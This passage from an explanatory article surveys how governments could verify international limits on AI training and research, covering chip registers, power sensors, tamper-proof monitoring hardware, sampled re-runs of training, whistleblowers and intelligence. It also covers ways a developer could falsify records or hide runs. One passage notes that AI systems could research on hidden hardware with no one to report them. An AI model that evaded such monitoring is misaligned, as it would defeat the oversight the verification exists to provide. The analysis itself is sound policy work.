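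Sensors could also measure how much power the chips use, so that inspectors could compare the work done with the work declared. But honest developers often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors who accepted that excess without question could miss a smaller secret run. Precise readings might require millions of sensors, one for each chip. Using one for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.

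A more ambitious design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), encloses the chip and a small monitoring processor in a tamper-proof box. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or block jobs that break the rules. The box could destroy the chip if forced open.

Limiting the connections between chips is a cruder method, but it needs no access to anyone's code. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a few dozen chips are enough to run a finished model for users. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between groups. Companies might accept this for chips that only serve customers, which would leave far fewer chips to monitor closely. The limit would hinder image and video services, and it will become less reliable as developers learn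 to train models over slower connections.

### Re-running a sample of the work

To let inspectors test a declared run, a developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code, data and settings. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next and compare the results. The formula for missing chips applies here too. If a developer had falsified 5% of 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one falsified interval and would take 6% of the original computation.

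Repeating an interval can fail to expose a false record, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips and a developer might be able to invent records that look reproducible. Researchers have proposed further tests for such fakes but have not solved the problem. Re-running also shows only that the declared work took place, so inspectors still need to know how much computing the chips did in total.

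Neither government would send its best model to a rival's laboratory for this test. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small, jointly guarded cluster. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, while the developer's side would control the room and everything that left it. Ideally, the only output would be "pass" or "fail". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes a workable scheme that combines such a shared data centre with special monitoring hardware in ordinary ones. Inspectors would then learn about a model without seeing the secret part, much as they did with Brazil's centrifuges.

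### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

A secret training run also requires the people involved to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. AI is already taking over work that once needed a large team, which could make reports less likely.

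In practice, the chances that individual staff would report a violation are not independent, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them. The Soviet germ weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff, but about 15 years passed before one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected.

Whistleblower programmes therefore need to make reporting safe. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of their employer's declarations, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. If everyone attends these meetings, attending does not arouse suspicion. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also points to the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors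 could also interview other employees, using an agreed list of questions to protect unrelated secrets.

Intelligence agencies can look for breaches without the other government's help. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But an intelligence agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the source, which makes it harder to convince other countries.

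Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each could in principle address all four questions. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one would catch it is 87.5%. The layers also make one another harder to defeat, since a government that wanted to tamper with a chip or a sensor would have to involve more people who might reveal it.

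### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimate these development times:

| Method | What it could show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical inspections | where declared chips are | under 1 year |
| Satellite images | large undeclared sites | under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | breaches that staff know about | under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | that a group is not part of a large training run | under 1 year |
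| Timed replies from chips | roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples | that declared work took place | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG devices | what each chip is doing | 2–5 years |

The estimates date from November 2024 and assume strong political support. In June 2026, Scher still listed checking chip use among the methods that need substantial research. Governments that need to act quickly could let inspectors read the code, which requires no new technology but exposes the developer's most valuable secrets.

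Interest in verification is growing. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, advises the US government to speed up work on verification. Unlike most proposals in this field, that work would be useful even if the US and China never agree on a limit.

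### Research leaves fewer traces

A halt like the one MIRI proposes would restrict research, unlike the rule on declaring training runs. Scher examines 28 ways to enforce limits on research, most of them forms of verification. Developing about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, so researchers could have developed many of these innovations on equipment that inspectors would not be looking for.

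Researchers would find it harder to finish developing new methods in secret, because they would eventually have to test them on more chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody had used before the agreement. This could stop a secret group from applying its discoveries in the biggest data centres, but not in a hidden one.

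Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects. At known companies, AI programs could review code and report only suspected breaches. Inspectors could also work permanently inside a company, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher estimates that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. It is also of little use for predicting the effect on a project that a government itself has ordered.

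Such checks also seriously threaten liberty. Software that watches researchers' computers for forbidden ideas could help a government suppress legitimate science or political opposition. If AI systems come to do most AI research, monitoring them would raise fewer objections, but they could also work on easily hidden hardware with no human colleagues to report them.

### What nobody can reliably check yet

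Nobody can yet verify how all copies of a finished model are being used. Inspectors would have to know about every running copy and confirm that each had the agreed safeguards. Small-scale use needs few chips, and Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that occupy thousands of chips for months.

The most promising approach is to keep a model's weights in a few heavily guarded data centres and monitor those sites. They would have to be secure against the developer's own staff and government as well as outside thieves. This approach would not work for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Encryption could in theory make weights usable only on approved chips, but that depends on chip security that does not yet exist.

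Inspectors could confirm that the model they were testing was the one in use by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' weights. The methods for this are nearly complete in theory. But a match would not show that the tests had found everything the model could do, or that the developer had no better model elsewhere.

The timing of checks matters as much as their accuracy, because a finished model is easy to copy. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge a suspicious run, and penalties agreed in advance.

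### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's main argument is that monitors would learn more than whether a country is complying. Regular reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing supply is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, they might reveal when the laboratory's next model is due. The other government could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

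A government that fears its data will reveal secrets will release less of it, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which reveal more secrets. Better analysis can find more violations in the same data, but it also finds more secrets, so a technical advance may leave the governments further from agreement.

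The history of nuclear testing supports Daley's point about opponents' demands. The Reagan administration insisted on close-range measurements, although seismologists could have achieved similar accuracy from a distance after a few calibration tests. Something similar is happening with AI. Trump's adviser David Sacks said of a possible agreement with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks is right about many of the technical methods, which can't yet verify compliance, but he overlooks the inspections and chip registers that governments could set up within a year.

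But the cycle is not inevitable. In 1988, the Soviet Union and the United States were willing to measure each other's nuclear explosions, and this more intrusive method helped them reach an agreement that the US Senate approved unanimously. Better monitoring can also disclose less. If a shared data centre released only "pass" or "fail", improving its tests would not automatically expose more secrets. Daley accepts this in principle but doubts that anyone has shown it can work against a state.

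Daley's remedy begins with what he calls filterability. Monitoring should be designed to separate evidence of compliance from unrelated information, rather than relying only on monitors' promises to ignore the latter. The inspected country should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley also wants an independent or jointly trusted panel to test claims that someone could evade the rules, using scenarios agreed in advance. The panel would publish how likely each kind of evasion was to succeed but keep the dangerous details secret. Opponents could still reject the panel, but they would have to argue about a measured risk, which Washington and Moscow never did when they disputed whether to allow three or seven inspections a year.

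Finally, Daley recommends joint experiments before governments settle into fixed positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the 1996 nuclear test ban. For AI, the cycles of experiments would need to be much shorter, perhaps starting with unofficial work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is an early example. In it, Chinese and Western researchers examine which claims about AI the two countries could check, and conclude that practical arrangements still need research, testing and the involvement of both governments.

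### The case for optimism

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He examined the strongest inspection systems for nuclear agreements that aimed to prevent the spread of weapons, limit American and Soviet arsenals, or ban tests. None of these systems had a known major failure, and they detected the few known serious violations. Weaker earlier systems failed, most notably by missing undeclared nuclear sites.

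Baker argues that preparation could reduce the main difficulties of checking compliance with limits on AI to a level that governments have managed before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons, so governments might also be willing to reveal where their data centres are. Inspecting large data centres could cost about as much as nuclear inspections. But researchers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what is on them.

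The record of past agreements is encouraging about cooperation but is weaker evidence about detection. Undiscovered violations would not appear in it, and the strongest verification systems faced only a few known attempts to cheat. Detection also does not always save an agreement. The INF Treaty collapsed even though the United States had identified what it considered a banned Russian missile.

Baker also notes that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. Inspectors checked research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear sites, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Governments tightened the rules after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Learning from such failures is riskier with AI, because destroying a secret data centre would not recover a model that someone had already copied out of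 it.

A limited start still makes sense, and Baker and Daley largely agree on this. The two governments could exchange chip inventories for a few commercial data centres, let inspectors check a sample, and see what the visits revealed. Even that would go further than anything they have put into practice. In mid-November 2026 their planned channel for reporting AI incidents was not yet operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and warnings still depended on senior officials contacting each other directly.
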